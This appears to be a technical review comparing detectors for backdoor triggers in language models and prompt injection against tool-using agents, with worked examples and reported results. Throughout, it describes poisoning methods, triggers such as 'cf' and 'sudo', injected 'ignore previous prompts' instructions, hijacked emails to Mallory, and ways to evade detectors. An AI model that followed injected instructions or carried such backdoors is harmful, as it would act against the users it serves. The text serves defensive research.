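For the backdoor tests, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 52,000 instructions. They inserted a trigger into 5% of the instructions and replaced those answers with a fixed refusal. The test prompts were film reviews, open questions and text messages, and half of the prompts contained the trigger. For most of the prompt-injection tests, they appended an instruction to ignore previous prompts and print a letter of apology. They also tried misleading tags, such as "#Disappointed" at the end of a favourable review.

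| Attack | AUROC of UniGuardian |
|---|---|
| Backdoor, trigger "cf" | 0.936–0.999 |
| Backdoor, trigger "I watched 3D movies" | 0.960–0.998 |
| Backdoor, either "cf" or "bb" is enough | 0.984–0.998 |
| Prompt injection, including one set of jailbreaks | 0.749–0.895 |
| Misleading tags | 0.753–0.812 |
| Human-written jailbreaks from the HarmBench collection | 0.962–0.993 |
| Harmful requests reworded by an attack model | 0.669 |

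The backdoor results fit the argument from reliable activation. Prompt injection is harder to detect, probably because an injected instruction spreads its effect over many words. Masking four words of a long instruction may leave enough of it for the model to follow. Rewording spreads the effect even further, and when the instruction was reworded, UniGuardian did worse than asking a language model whether the prompt should be allowed, which scored 0.812.

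The detector did better on two interchangeable triggers than one might expect, given that when both are present, masking one should leave the other controlling the output. The task was easier because two thirds of the triggered prompts contained only one of the triggers. But if the detector had done no better than chance on the remaining third, its AUROC could not have been much above 0.83, so it must have worked on many of those prompts too.

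The high scores for human-written jailbreaks are harder to explain, because these prompts persuade the model in ordinary language and have no planted trigger. Length may be part of the reason. They are often long, and a longer prompt gets more masked copies, which makes an extreme highest score more likely.

Lin and colleagues counted only successful attacks. For backdoors and prompt injection, a larger Llama model judged whether each attack had produced its intended output. This is reasonable for a detector of active attacks, which doesn't need to flag a trigger that has no effect. But it means that every attack in the comparison had changed the model's behaviour, while no such requirement applied to the clean prompts. The comparison therefore favours a score based on influence, and it doesn't show how an equally influential benign word would have scored.

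Good results on one kind of model may not carry over to another. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the strongest defence adapted from earlier work caught an average of 54.8% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%.

### The rule about "cf"

One further experiment comes closest to a plain leave-one-out test. Lin and colleagues injected a rule that the model should refuse, in a fixed sentence, any question containing "cf". They then inserted "cf" at a random place in some questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, without changing the mathematics. This time the detector masked each word exactly once and took the highest standardised shift. The AUROC was 0.934 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.959 for one with 70 billion.

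This is some of the best evidence for relying on influence alone, because clean maths problems contain many decisive words. Masking a price or a quantity can change the whole solution, yet "cf" usually stood out more. This is probably because a maths problem has several important numbers, which lower one another's z-scores. By the formula √((n − k)/k), from the discussion of robust statistics, a single influential word among 50 has a z-score of 7, but five equally influential words have z-scores of only 3 each. This effect would not protect a clean prompt with just one decisive word.

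The oddness of "cf" would also have been enough to find it in many cases. ONION, an older detector, looks for words that make a text less fluent and doesn't measure their influence on the model's answer. It matched UniGuardian's 0.934 on the smaller model but reached only 0.832 on the larger one.

The rule itself is a bigger problem, because "Refuse if the question contains 'cf'" is a conditional instruction, and legitimate prompts often contain those too. Suppose a teacher gives a homework assistant the rule "Refuse if the question contains the word 'graded'" and puts that word on the questions students must answer on their own. If a student pastes in "Graded: a baker sells 12 loaves at £3 each. How much does she earn?", the model correctly refuses.

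In the same test, masking "Graded" removes the reason to refuse, so the model would start solving the problem and the probability of the refusal would fall sharply. Masking "12" or "loaves" makes almost no difference, because the model refuses whatever the numbers are. One word has nearly all the influence, just as "cf" did. The score depends only on the logits, so if the model follows both rules equally reliably, "Graded" and "cf" should get about the same score. Lin and colleagues counted the questions with "cf" as attacks because they had injected the rule themselves, which the logits don't show. Their test detects that a conditional rule has taken effect.

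Lin and colleagues say that this experiment supports separating the clean and injected questions in this setting, but doesn't guarantee a smaller effect for every benign word. The teacher's rule shows how a benign word could be an exception. The detector would then wrongly flag the questions where the rule is needed and accept the ones where it doesn't apply.

A defender of the view could reply that a trained backdoor may shift the output further than any written instruction. The backdoored prompts did get the most extreme suspicion scores, but Lin and colleagues compared them with ordinary reviews, questions and messages, not with benign rules that had taken effect. For the two rules here, raising the threshold until the detector accepts "Graded" would make it accept "cf" too.

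## The view that influence needs a second signal

If "Graded" and "cf" have the same influence on the answer, a detector needs another way to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues argue that influence alone can't reliably distinguish a trigger from a decisive word, so their detector, UNMASK, also measures how well each word fits the rest of its prompt. The word "sudo" is unexpected in a request for a sorting function, whereas "not" is one of the few words that fit the gap in "Do ___ delete the backups". Poor fit alone isn't enough either, because a typing error can look as out of place as a trigger without affecting the answer.

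### How UNMASK scores a word

UNMASK works on masked diffusion language models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in step by step. During training, the model learns to predict tokens that have been randomly replaced with a mask token, using the visible text on either side. Because it has learned to fill gaps anywhere, it can estimate how likely each word of the prompt is, given the words before and after it. A model that sees only the words before a gap can't do this directly.

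To measure a word's influence, the detector masks that word in the prompt and compares the model's predictions with and without it, both made while the whole answer is still blank. It computes the KL divergence at each of 128 answer positions and averages the five largest values.

This takes one step of prediction instead of a complete answer. To justify this shortcut, Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a word's expected remaining influence on the whole answer is largest before any token appears. Once the model has revealed part of its answer, that part already reflects some of the word's effect, so less remains. Test results on three poisoned models were mostly consistent with this, with the trigger's influence peaking within the first eight of 128 steps in 86% to 99% of prompts.

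But the proof concerns the whole answer, while UNMASK examines one position at a time. Wang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which this difference hides a word's entire effect, and the same can happen with an ordinary negation. Suppose the prompt is "Name two colours, each red or blue, that do not match". With "not", the model answers "red, blue" or "blue, red" with equal probability. Without it, the model answers "red, red" or "blue, blue", also with equal probability. In both cases, each position is equally likely to be red or blue, so every KL divergence is zero, even though removing "not" changes every possible answer.

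For the second measurement, Wang and colleagues compare two explanations of a word's presence. Either the word belongs with the text around it, or it landed there regardless of that text. Let c be the word's probability given all the other words in the prompt, and let m be its probability when the whole prompt is masked. The word then has probability c under the first explanation and m under the second. The probability of the other words is the same under both, so it cancels. If the two explanations are equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the second one a probability of

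independence = m / (m + c)

This is the independence score. It is close to 0 when the other words strongly support the word, exactly 0.5 when they make no difference, and above 0.5 when they make the word less likely than it would be in a blank prompt. The suspicion score multiplies the two measurements:

suspicion = influence × independence

A prompt's score is the highest suspicion score among its words, and the word with that score is the suspected trigger. All the numbers come from the model under test. The masked copies used to compute the influence scores also provide c, and one more copy, with everything masked, provides m for every word.

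The independence score is not the probability that a word is a trigger. It assumes an alternative in which the word comes from the model's general word frequencies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers don't choose triggers this way. The assumption is fairly accurate for a user who picks a code word at random.

### A worked example

Suppose that masking any one of these four words shifts the output by an average of 3 nats over five positions: "not" in "Do not delete the backups", "Priya" in "Email the signed contract to Priya", "sudo" in the sorting request, and "heron" in "Begin your reply with the code word heron". For "heron", nearly all the change would be in the first word of the reply, where a divergence of 15 nats would be enough to give that average. The probabilities below are invented.

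| Word | m (prompt masked) | c (other words visible) | Independence | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Priya | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.020 | 0.059 |
| heron | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| sudo | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.909 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each of their 40 poisoned models, ranging from 0.018 to 1.348. "Not" would pass under all of them, so the second signal distinguishes it from a trigger, which influence alone could not do. "Sudo" and "heron" would both be flagged under all of them, although "heron" is a legitimate code word that the user wants the model to obey. "Priya" would pass under the highest threshold and be flagged under the lowest. A reader can tell from the other words that a name belongs in the gap, but not which name.

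The thresholds belong to particular models and sets of prompts, so this comparison is rough. Still, rewriting the score shows how much support a word needs:

suspicion = influence / (1 + c/m)

At 3 nats, a word falls below the lowest threshold only if the rest of the prompt makes it at least 166 times more likely than in a blank prompt. For the highest threshold, 1.23 times is enough. If the phrase "code word" made "heron" ten times more likely, its score would fall to 0.27, still far above the lowest threshold.

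Some negations also lack support. The gap in "I am ___ allergic to penicillin" could hold "severely", "also" or "not", so c for "not" might be only 0.05. Its score would then be 0.22, even though overlooking that word would be a serious mistake for a doctor's assistant. The score doesn't measure a word's importance to the user, and "not" passed in the first example because the grammar almost required it.

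The word "graded" appears both in the teacher's rule about it and in the question that the student pastes in. A model that can see the rule may guess the masked word from the other occurrence, which raises c and lowers the score. But "cf" also appears in the rule that Lin and colleagues injected, so an attacker could benefit in the same way.

### How well UNMASK worked

Besides the eight models that react to "sudo", Wang and colleagues tested 32 that they had poisoned by applying eight trigger-and-output pairs to each of four base models. The triggers included "flummoxed" and "kerfuffle", and the outputs ranged from a false claim about vaccines to an instruction to delete every file in the home directory. At a 5% false-positive rate, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts on average. The best of seven defences adapted from other kinds of model, which measured how improbable a prompt's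 words were on average, detected 54.8%. UNMASK identified the trigger word more than 99% of the time and took less than a second per prompt.

These are very strong results for unusual words inserted into ordinary prompts. Much of the success comes from the independence score, which on its own detected 84% to 100% of triggered prompts on the four "sudo" models built from LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, and 66% to 99% on the models with other triggers. Adding influence raised the lowest rate from 66% to 99%, but influence alone did much worse in most settings.

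The independence score seems to measure more than how odd a word looks in ordinary language. When Wang and colleagues took m and c from a clean copy of the base model instead of the poisoned one, detection on their own 32 models fell from 99% to 46%. The poisoning had apparently changed how the model predicts the trigger word itself. This may favour "heron", because the model hasn't been trained on it in the same way, and the word's real independence score could be lower than the 0.5 in the example.

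An attacker might try to avoid detection by using a common word as the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested this by retraining the code-injection backdoor with "please", "given" and "function" as triggers. "Given" appears in 23% of clean coding instructions and "function" in 15%. UNMASK still detected all the triggered prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. However, the trigger always stood at the front of the prompt, where "function" is out of place. The test therefore doesn't show whether UNMASK would detect a common word where a reader would expect it.

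Triggers of several words are harder to detect in principle, because UNMASK masks one token at a time and the remaining words can support the missing one. Detection was perfect for "sudo ocean" in all four tasks. For "ember glacier" it was perfect in three tasks and 85% in the other, and for "beautiful butterfly gone" it ranged from 61% to 100%. This pattern is expected, since "beautiful" makes "butterfly" easy to guess, and a complete, natural sentence would probably be even harder to detect. Attackers can also train a backdoor to keep the trigger's measured influence low, but in the one setup that Wang and colleagues tried, this mostly destroyed the backdoor.

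The choice of clean prompts makes these results limited evidence about legitimate decisive words. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and 100 clean ones, which Wang and colleagues made by deleting the trigger from the same prompts. This is a sensible control because it keeps topics and phrasing the same in both groups, but they didn't select the clean prompts for containing decisive words that are hard to predict. If one prompt in 50 contained an arbitrary code word, UNMASK could flag every such prompt and still have a false-positive rate below 5%. Their false-positive checks on unpoisoned models don't single out such prompts either.

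A mistake could also have lasting effects, because Wang and colleagues use the detected trigger to repair the model. They train a copy to answer prompts containing the trigger the way the original answers the same prompts without it. This reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 95% to 1%. If UNMASK wrongly flagged "heron" as a trigger, the same training would teach the model to ignore a legitimate instruction.

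### Surprise without influence

ONION, the older detector that matched UniGuardian on one of the "cf" tests, measures only how badly a word fits. In Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, the suspicion score is

suspicion of word i = perplexity of the text − perplexity without word i

Perplexity measures how badly a language model, here the small model GPT-2, predicts a text. Removing "cf" from "I really love cf this 3D movie" makes the sentence much more predictable, so "cf" gets a high score. Qi and colleagues deleted high-scoring words before a text classifier processed the sentence. Across five attacks, this lowered the success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point.

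The method also deleted an average of 0.63 words, mostly rare ones, from each clean film-review sentence. In one triggered sentence, it removed "screen" along with the trigger "mn". Qi and colleagues consider such mistakes nearly harmless, and they often are when the task is to judge whether a film review is favourable. Accuracy was 90.3% on clean sentences that lost no words and 83.3% on those that lost one, though sentences with rare words may already be harder to classify.

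An instruction can tolerate fewer such losses. "Not" is fairly safe, since "Do delete the backups" is no more fluent than the original. An uncommon name is at risk because GPT-2 assigns rare words a low probability wherever they appear, so ONION would probably flag "Heron" by mistake too. UNMASK handles names better because a rare name has a low m as well as a low c, and the ratio removes the effect of rarity.

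According to *RAP* (2021), ONION also fails to remove triggers that are natural sentences, because inserting one hardly changes the perplexity.

### Unusual certainty in the answer

The output may provide a signal that the prompt does not. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when a model generates ten tokens in a row with a probability above 0.99 each. The paper bases this test on repetition in training. If an attacker puts the same target text in 1,000 of 10,000 training examples, three passes through the data train the model on that text 3,000 times, but on each clean answer only three times. The model should therefore reproduce the attacker's text with near certainty, whereas a normal answer has points where several continuations are plausible.

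Across three language models and three datasets, ConfGuard detected 94% to nearly 100% of triggered prompts on average and added almost no delay. Average false-positive rates were mostly below 10%, but reached 18.6% for the Qwen model on a set of common-sense questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen those or similar questions in training. If so, ConfGuard was responding to memorised text even when no attacker had planted it. The method also transferred poorly to masked diffusion models. The UNMASK study's adapted version caught at most half of the triggered prompts in any group, and even clean answers from these models can contain long runs of near-certain tokens.

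ConfGuard would not flag a negation or a name as long as the answer can vary. It would accept an email to Priya, for example, because there are many ways to write one. It can also detect a name that is itself a trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that produces a prepared answer when a user asks about "the America President Trump". UNMASK could easily miss this trigger because the surrounding words make it predictable. With invented values of 0.00001 for m and 0.5 for c, an influence of 3 nats would give a suspicion score of 0.00006.

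Whether a legitimate code word sets off ConfGuard's alarm depends on what the rule demands. A rule to start the reply with "heron" makes only a token or two more certain. But if the rule is "If a customer mentions 'heron', reply with exactly this safety notice", followed by the notice, a competent model copies the notice with near certainty and sets off the alarm. The teacher's fixed refusal could do the same. ConfGuard would have much less to detect in a backdoor without a fixed output, such as the one that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish.

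### Persistence under rewording

Another approach checks whether a text classifier's label changes when the input is reworded. *ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT to paraphrase each input. Paraphrasing preserves the meaning, so a clean input should keep its label, but it will probably remove any trigger, so a triggered input should return to its true label.

Simple paraphrase requests often left the trigger in place, so Yan and colleagues searched automatically for better requests and found styles such as "gossiping like a school girl". They report an average F1 score of 90.1%, compared with 80.3% for ONION. F1 combines the share of triggered inputs that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

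Paraphrasing suits negation better than any measure of surprise does. "Leave the backups where they are" makes the same request as the original without using "not", so the answer should stay the same. A name has no synonym, so the paraphrase must keep it. If "Email the signed contract to Priya" becomes "Send her the signed contract", the model can no longer tell whom to write to, and the changed answer looks like evidence of a trigger.

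A code word causes even more trouble because its exact form matters. "Begin your reply with the name of a wading bird" is a reasonable paraphrase that breaks the instruction. A paraphraser could avoid this by keeping every word that looks deliberate, but then it might also keep the trigger. This happened when Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase a book review containing the trigger phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience". ChatGPT treated the phrase as part of the review's meaning and wrote that the book was "mostly for fixing your conscience". The paraphraser therefore has to identify which words matter legitimately before the detector can use its output to do the same.

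Persistence can also count as evidence for a trigger if the test keeps the suspect words and changes the text around them. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) compared planted triggers that switch off safety training in five models with other strings that contest competitors had found to have the same effect. They added phrases such as "Be concise", changed capital letters and inserted punctuation. Adding phrases changed the measured harmfulness of the responses by 5% to 73% for the real triggers and by an average of 28% to 141% for the other strings. The real trigger was more stable in every model.

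Bhasin and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a large or small change in output after adding a phrase indicates a trigger. One step of their method treats a large change as a sign of a real trigger. Their comparison with the contest strings supports the opposite rule, but those strings were also attacks. A good model shouldn't delete the backups when "Be concise" is added to "Do not delete the backups", and it should still follow an instruction to write to Priya or begin with "heron" after a similar addition. A detector that treats stability as suspicious would therefore have trouble with all three instructions.

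### Moving the suspect text to other inputs

An attacker wants a trigger to work in many different prompts, so a detector can test whether it does. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, developed this test for images:

1. Find the region of the image that most influences the classifier's decision, using a heat map computed from gradients.
2. Paste that region onto 100 clean images and count how many the classifier now assigns to the original image's class.
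3. Repeat the test with random noise in the same region, and record how confident the classifier remains.
4. Raise an alarm if the region changes many decisions while the noise leaves the classifier confident.

The noise controls for size. A large harmless object can change a decision just by covering other parts of the picture, but noise of the same size would also disrupt the classifier. A malicious patch changes the decision because of its content. Chou and colleagues expect small benign objects to fail the takeover test, since they usually can't outweigh the rest of a picture.

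The results varied with the attack. SentiNet detected 99.2% of successful attacks on a tampered face-recognition model, with false positives below 1%. On a model that misread stop signs bearing a yellow flower, it detected 85% and wrongly flagged 13.1% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to coarser heat maps, which included unrelated parts of the sign.

The equivalent test for text is to insert the suspect word into unrelated prompts and check whether the same output recurs. "Sudo" would produce the file-deleting command every time. "Not" would change many answers, but in different ways, because the outputs for "do not translate this" and "do not delete this" have nothing in common. "Priya" would usually have no effect on a maths problem or a sorting function. The test has to check for one recurring output because a detector that counted any change would also flag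 "not".

In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a text version called BEAT to detect backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. BEAT places the incoming prompt after a harmful request that the model normally refuses. The model still refuses if the prompt is ordinary, but complies if it contains a trigger. To detect this change, BEAT samples ten replies, keeps the first ten words of each, and measures how far their meaning has moved from the model's usual refusals. At a 5% false-positive rate, BEAT detected every triggered prompt in the main experiments, which covered eight attacks and included the closed model GPT-3.5-turbo.

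On the same attacks, Yi and colleagues tried a form of leave-one-out that deleted each word in turn and recorded the largest change in the output's meaning. It detected only 20% to 37% of triggered prompts on average, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. They attribute this partly to triggers of several words, which may still work after one word is deleted. For this kind of backdoor, measuring how a text changed the model's response to an unrelated request worked much better than measuring how each word changed the response to the text itself. But BEAT would probably miss a trigger that makes a model write malicious code but leaves its refusals intact.

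A code word's test result depends on how much text the detector moves to another prompt. The word "heron" alone does nothing in a request for a sorting function, but the whole sentence "Begin your reply with the code word heron" works in almost any prompt. So does "Answer in French", and both instructions are legitimate. BEAT moves the whole prompt and measures any change in the opening words of a refusal, so a refusal in French may raise an alarm even though the model has refused just as firmly.

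Moving only the word into other messages doesn't always distinguish a legitimate word from a malicious trigger either. Suppose a company trains its support assistant to pass a conversation to a manager whenever a customer writes "heron". The word then has the same effect in any message, just as "sudo" does in a tampered model, so a transfer test would flag it every time.

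## The view that the origin of the influential text decides

The teacher's rule about "graded" and the injected rule about "cf" have the same effect on the model, but only the teacher is entitled to decide when a homework assistant should refuse. The injected rule comes from a stranger whose web page the assistant happened to read. If a decisive word is legitimate when it comes from someone entitled to decide, a detector should compare the influence of different sources instead of looking for one large value.

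Judging text by its origin suits agents, because the software that assembles the model's input can record which text the user typed and which text a tool returned. The model receives a single stream of tokens, but the software can label its parts. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which controls what agents may pass on to one another, takes these labels from the connectors that fetch the data, never from the wording of a message. An email therefore can't gain authority by claiming to come from the user.

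Comparing sources also changes how ordinary decisive words affect the alarm. When a user writes "Do not delete the backups", the influence of "not" counts as the user's, so a more decisive "not" makes an alarm less likely. The same is true of "Priya", and of "heron" when the user asks for it as a code word.

### How CausalArmor compares sources

CausalArmor, the detector by Kim and colleagues, checks an agent just before the agent takes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a message or writing a file. It treats each tool result as one untrusted span.

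1. The agent proposes an action Y, such as a call to the email tool with a recipient and a message. If the context contains no untrusted text, the action goes ahead.
2. A smaller model computes the probability of Y three or more times: with the full context, without the user's request, and without each untrusted span in turn.
3. The detector takes the log-probability drop from removing each part and divides it by the number of tokens in Y.
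4. The detector flags a span if its influence exceeds that of the user's request minus a margin τ.
5. Another model rewrites the flagged spans, removing instructions and keeping facts that the user's request needs.
6. The software blanks out the agent's reasoning after the first flagged span, and the agent chooses an action again.

The smaller model is needed because many commercial models don't provide the probabilities the calculation requires. Kim and colleagues use a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and rely on earlier evidence that leave-one-out scores from small and large models agree.

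Suppose an agent proposes a 20-token email in each of two cases. In the first, the user has written "Email the signed contract to Priya" and a tool has returned the contract. In the second, the user has asked for a summary of unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the contract to Mallory. The values below are invented.

| Proposed action | Influence of the user's request | Influence of the tool's text |
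|---|---|---|
| Email to Priya | 40 nats, or 2.0 per token | 6 nats, or 0.3 per token |
| Email to Mallory | 2 nats, or 0.1 per token | 40 nats, or 2.0 per token |

Both actions depend heavily on one source, so the largest value is the same in both cases. At τ = 0, CausalArmor accepts the email to Priya and flags the text that led to the email to Mallory. Raising τ makes the detector stricter. At τ = 1.8, it would also flag the contract in the first case, because 0.3 is more than 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2.

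Dividing by length has no effect at τ = 0, because both sides of the comparison are divided by the same number. It matters for other values of τ, because without it the same τ would mean something different for a short action and a long one.

If the alarm is false, cleaning a span does less harm than blocking the action, because the agent can still complete the task as long as the cleaner leaves the necessary facts in place. Blanking out the reasoning helps because the agent may already have accepted the injected instruction and written a plan around it. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

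Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that an attack succeeds:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the untrusted text is removed, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours the right action over a malicious one. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the bound is about 1.7%. But the proof assumes that cleaning makes γ positive, so the bound doesn't cover injections that the detector misses or the cleaner leaves in place.

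### How well it worked

The hardest test used DoomArena, a benchmark in which another language model acts as the attacker. The attacker reads the agent's conversation with a customer and inserts instructions suited to that conversation into a shop's product catalogue. The agent ran on Gemini-3-Pro.

| Defence | Attack success | Success on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 73.6% |
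| PIGuard, a trained injection classifier | 5.6% | 55.1% |
| CausalArmor | 3.7% | 71.0% |

CausalArmor stopped slightly more attacks than PIGuard and preserved far more of the agent's ordinary performance, though benign tasks took 38% longer than with no defence. Kim and colleagues did not report whether customers still got what they wanted during an attack, because the attacker could delete information the task required.

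The drop in task success was larger on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Success on tasks without an attack fell from 92.8% to 86.6% for Gemini-3-Pro and from 89.4% to 82.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, but rose by almost three points for the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash. Attacks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time with any of the three models.

An attacker might avoid detection by spreading an instruction over several documents so that no single one has much influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that natural-language attacks usually need one decisive passage, and CausalArmor did well against the multi-step attacks in AgentDojo. Repeating the whole instruction could be easier than splitting it. If two web pages contain the same command, both could have almost no measured influence, as with redundant words in a prompt. The user's request would also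 have little influence on the malicious action, so the detector would be comparing values close to zero. Removing groups of spans together, which Kim and colleagues suggest as future work, would address this.

### Removing the user's request instead

The comparison can also work without probabilities. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time with the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. The neutral request tells the agent to summarize the content and follow any instructions in it. If both runs produce a similar tool call, the call apparently didn't depend on the user's request, so MELON stops the agent.

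If the user asked for a summary of unread emails, the second run would still forward the contract to Mallory, because the instruction to do so is in an email. If the user asked "Email the signed contract to Priya", the second run would contain the contract but no reason to send it. MELON records every call from the second run, because the agent may carry out an injected instruction earlier when it has no other task.

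With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced average attack success from 16.1% to 0.24%. Success on tasks without an attack fell from 80.4% to 68.0%.

### Why AttriGuard keeps the facts

Deleting untrusted text often removes facts that an agent needs. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and a banking tool supplies her account number, the agent can't make the payment without the tool's output. A test that deletes this output would stop a legitimate payment as well as a malicious one.

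*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to stop the text from acting as a command while keeping its information intact. Ideally, it would measure how much this lowers the log-probability of the proposed tool call. Since closed models don't provide log-probabilities, it checks whether the model proposes the same call again after the change.

A language model rewrites each tool result in up to three ways. It turns structured data into plain sentences, rewords instructions to the agent as descriptions of what the text says (an order to send a report turns into a remark that the text calls for sending one), and weakens claims that one action is necessary for another. Most of the experiments used only the first two changes.

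The agent then chooses its next action again, with the user's request and its own earlier actions unchanged. If it calls the same tool with the same details, the original call goes ahead. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the original call still serves the user's request. AttriGuard blocks calls that fail the test and tells the agent to continue with its task.

The rewritten text is used only for this check, and the agent acts on the original. When He, Zhu and colleagues let the agent act directly on rewritten text, its success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 70.6% to 61.8%, probably because rewriting lost useful details.

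In tests with four models, none of the fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard. It reduced success on ordinary tasks by about 3% on average and used about twice as many tokens. But Llama-3.3-70B lost roughly 20% on travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls. Every legitimate call has to reappear in the second run, so longer tasks have more chances for a false alarm.

He, Zhu and colleagues also gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini-2.5 and 9.8% with Llama-3.3. Against MELON, the same method succeeded in 82% of cases with Gemini-2.5.

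All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. A remark that the site had more detailed information was enough, without any command, because an agent looking for information might reasonably follow it. Rewriting such a remark as a plain fact doesn't change its effect.

### When untrusted text properly decides

He, Zhu and colleagues discuss a user who tells an agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page is untrusted, but the user has asked for its language to determine the recipient, so a rule that ignored everything on the page would make the task impossible.

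Comparing influence can work well here. Suppose the page is in English and the agent proposes an email to Alice. If the agent would choose between Alice and Bob at random without the page, removing the page halves the probability of the action, so its log-probability drops by log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Removing the user's request takes away any reason to send an email, so that drop should be much larger, and CausalArmor would accept the action.

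An instruction on the page to email Carol would need much more influence, because the user never mentioned her. He, Zhu and colleagues count this as an attack AttriGuard should stop. But an attacker who only wants Bob to receive the email can write the page in French. The page then influences the action exactly as the user specified, so none of these tests has anything to detect.

"Complete the to-do list in this file" delegates much more, because the user has asked the agent to do whatever the file contains, and anyone who can edit the file can add an item. He, Zhu and colleagues declare such tasks outside AttriGuard's scope when the file fully determines the action the attacker wants. They removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases from their evaluation. These exclusions also cover attacks that change only the agent's written answer, so not all 62 involve delegation.

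Zhu and colleagues kept tasks in which the user asks the agent to carry out instructions from elsewhere. MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 benign tasks, or 9.3%, and all nine were of this kind. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the bill gave the account number. The agent also made the payment when MELON replaced the user's request with a neutral one, so MELON treated the payment as an attack.

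Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, not detection errors. They have a point, since an attacker could have changed the account number on the bill. But the user asked for the payment, and a defence that blocks it prevents a legitimate task. Asking the user to confirm the account would be better, and He, Zhu and colleagues suggest confirmation as an alternative to blocking.

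CausalArmor's appendix on limitations covers split attacks, imperfect cleaning and the meaning of "causal", but not delegated tasks, although one of the paper's own examples is a delegated task. In that example, the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely. The notice contains a rent increase of 100, and an attacker has added to it a demand for a bank transfer. In the successful run, CausalArmor removes the demand and the agent then updates the rent.

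Comparing sources can't explain this success by itself, because both instructions are in the same file and CausalArmor scores the file as one span. The cleaning model has to decide which instruction the user would want the agent to follow. It could easily choose wrongly if the attacker wrote "Rent is now payable to this account" instead of an obviously strange demand.

### Influence and permission

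Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested delegation with 24 pairs of cases in which the user authorised the same action, such as a transfer to Alice. The user supplied a necessary detail, such as the account number, in one version of each pair, while a legitimate tool supplied the same detail in the other, and the resulting action was identical.

They reconstructed CausalArmor's score from the published description, because the code was unavailable, and computed it with a Llama model and a Gemma model. With both models, the action looked more suspicious in all 24 pairs when the detail came from the tool. At τ = 0, this changed the verdict from acceptance to an alarm in 20 pairs with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

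The length and unpredictability of the detail help explain the result. If a ten-digit account number is certain with its source present, and every digit is equally likely without it, removing the source lowers the log-probability by 10 × log 10, or about 23 nats. The page in the Alice-or-Bob example contributed only 0.69 nats, although it determined the recipient. The score measures how much a source contributes to predicting the action, and that contribution can be large even when the user has made every important decision.

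Ahad and colleagues also changed the action to an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to Mallory. This made the score more suspicious on average, so the score contains some evidence of an attack. But moving the detail from the user to a legitimate tool changed the score even more on average. With a threshold that flagged no authorised actions, the score detected only 25% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

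These cases were built to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in practice. Still, Ahad and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The user's request was the dominant influence on 75% of decisions when the user supplied the necessary detail, but on only 17% when the agent had to look it up.

CausalArmor can still perform well on ordinary tasks despite false alarms, because an alarm leads to cleaning. In a separate check of 26 benign decisions, the reconstructed defence raised an alarm on 18, and cleaning took about 2.4 seconds on average in those cases. If the cleaner preserves the account number, the user gets a delay instead of a failed payment. CausalArmor's good performance on benign tasks is therefore partly evidence that its cleaner works, and doesn't show that the influence score rarely mistakes legitimate text for an attack.

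False alarms do more harm with AttriGuard, which blocks the call. Ahad and colleagues ran it on 14 tasks with tool outputs that contradicted the user. It reduced the share of runs with the unauthorised result from 24.3% to 2.9%. But it also blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent failed to achieve the authorised result in all nine of those runs.

A more precise record of permission might help. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a defence that checks whether a complete chain of benign causes supports each action that changes something. For the payment to Alice, the chain could connect her name in the request to the account number in the bank's records. The check requires knowing what each source is allowed to determine, which a label such as "user" or "tool" doesn't specify.

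Even a trusted person may have permission to decide only some things. In an example from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), Alice lets her assistant book meetings at Bob's request. After five such requests, Bob asks the assistant to forward confidential revenue figures to his personal email address. The assistant should ask Alice first, because her permission covered only scheduling. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that asking an agent to find an email from a particular sender doesn't make everything in that email trustworthy.

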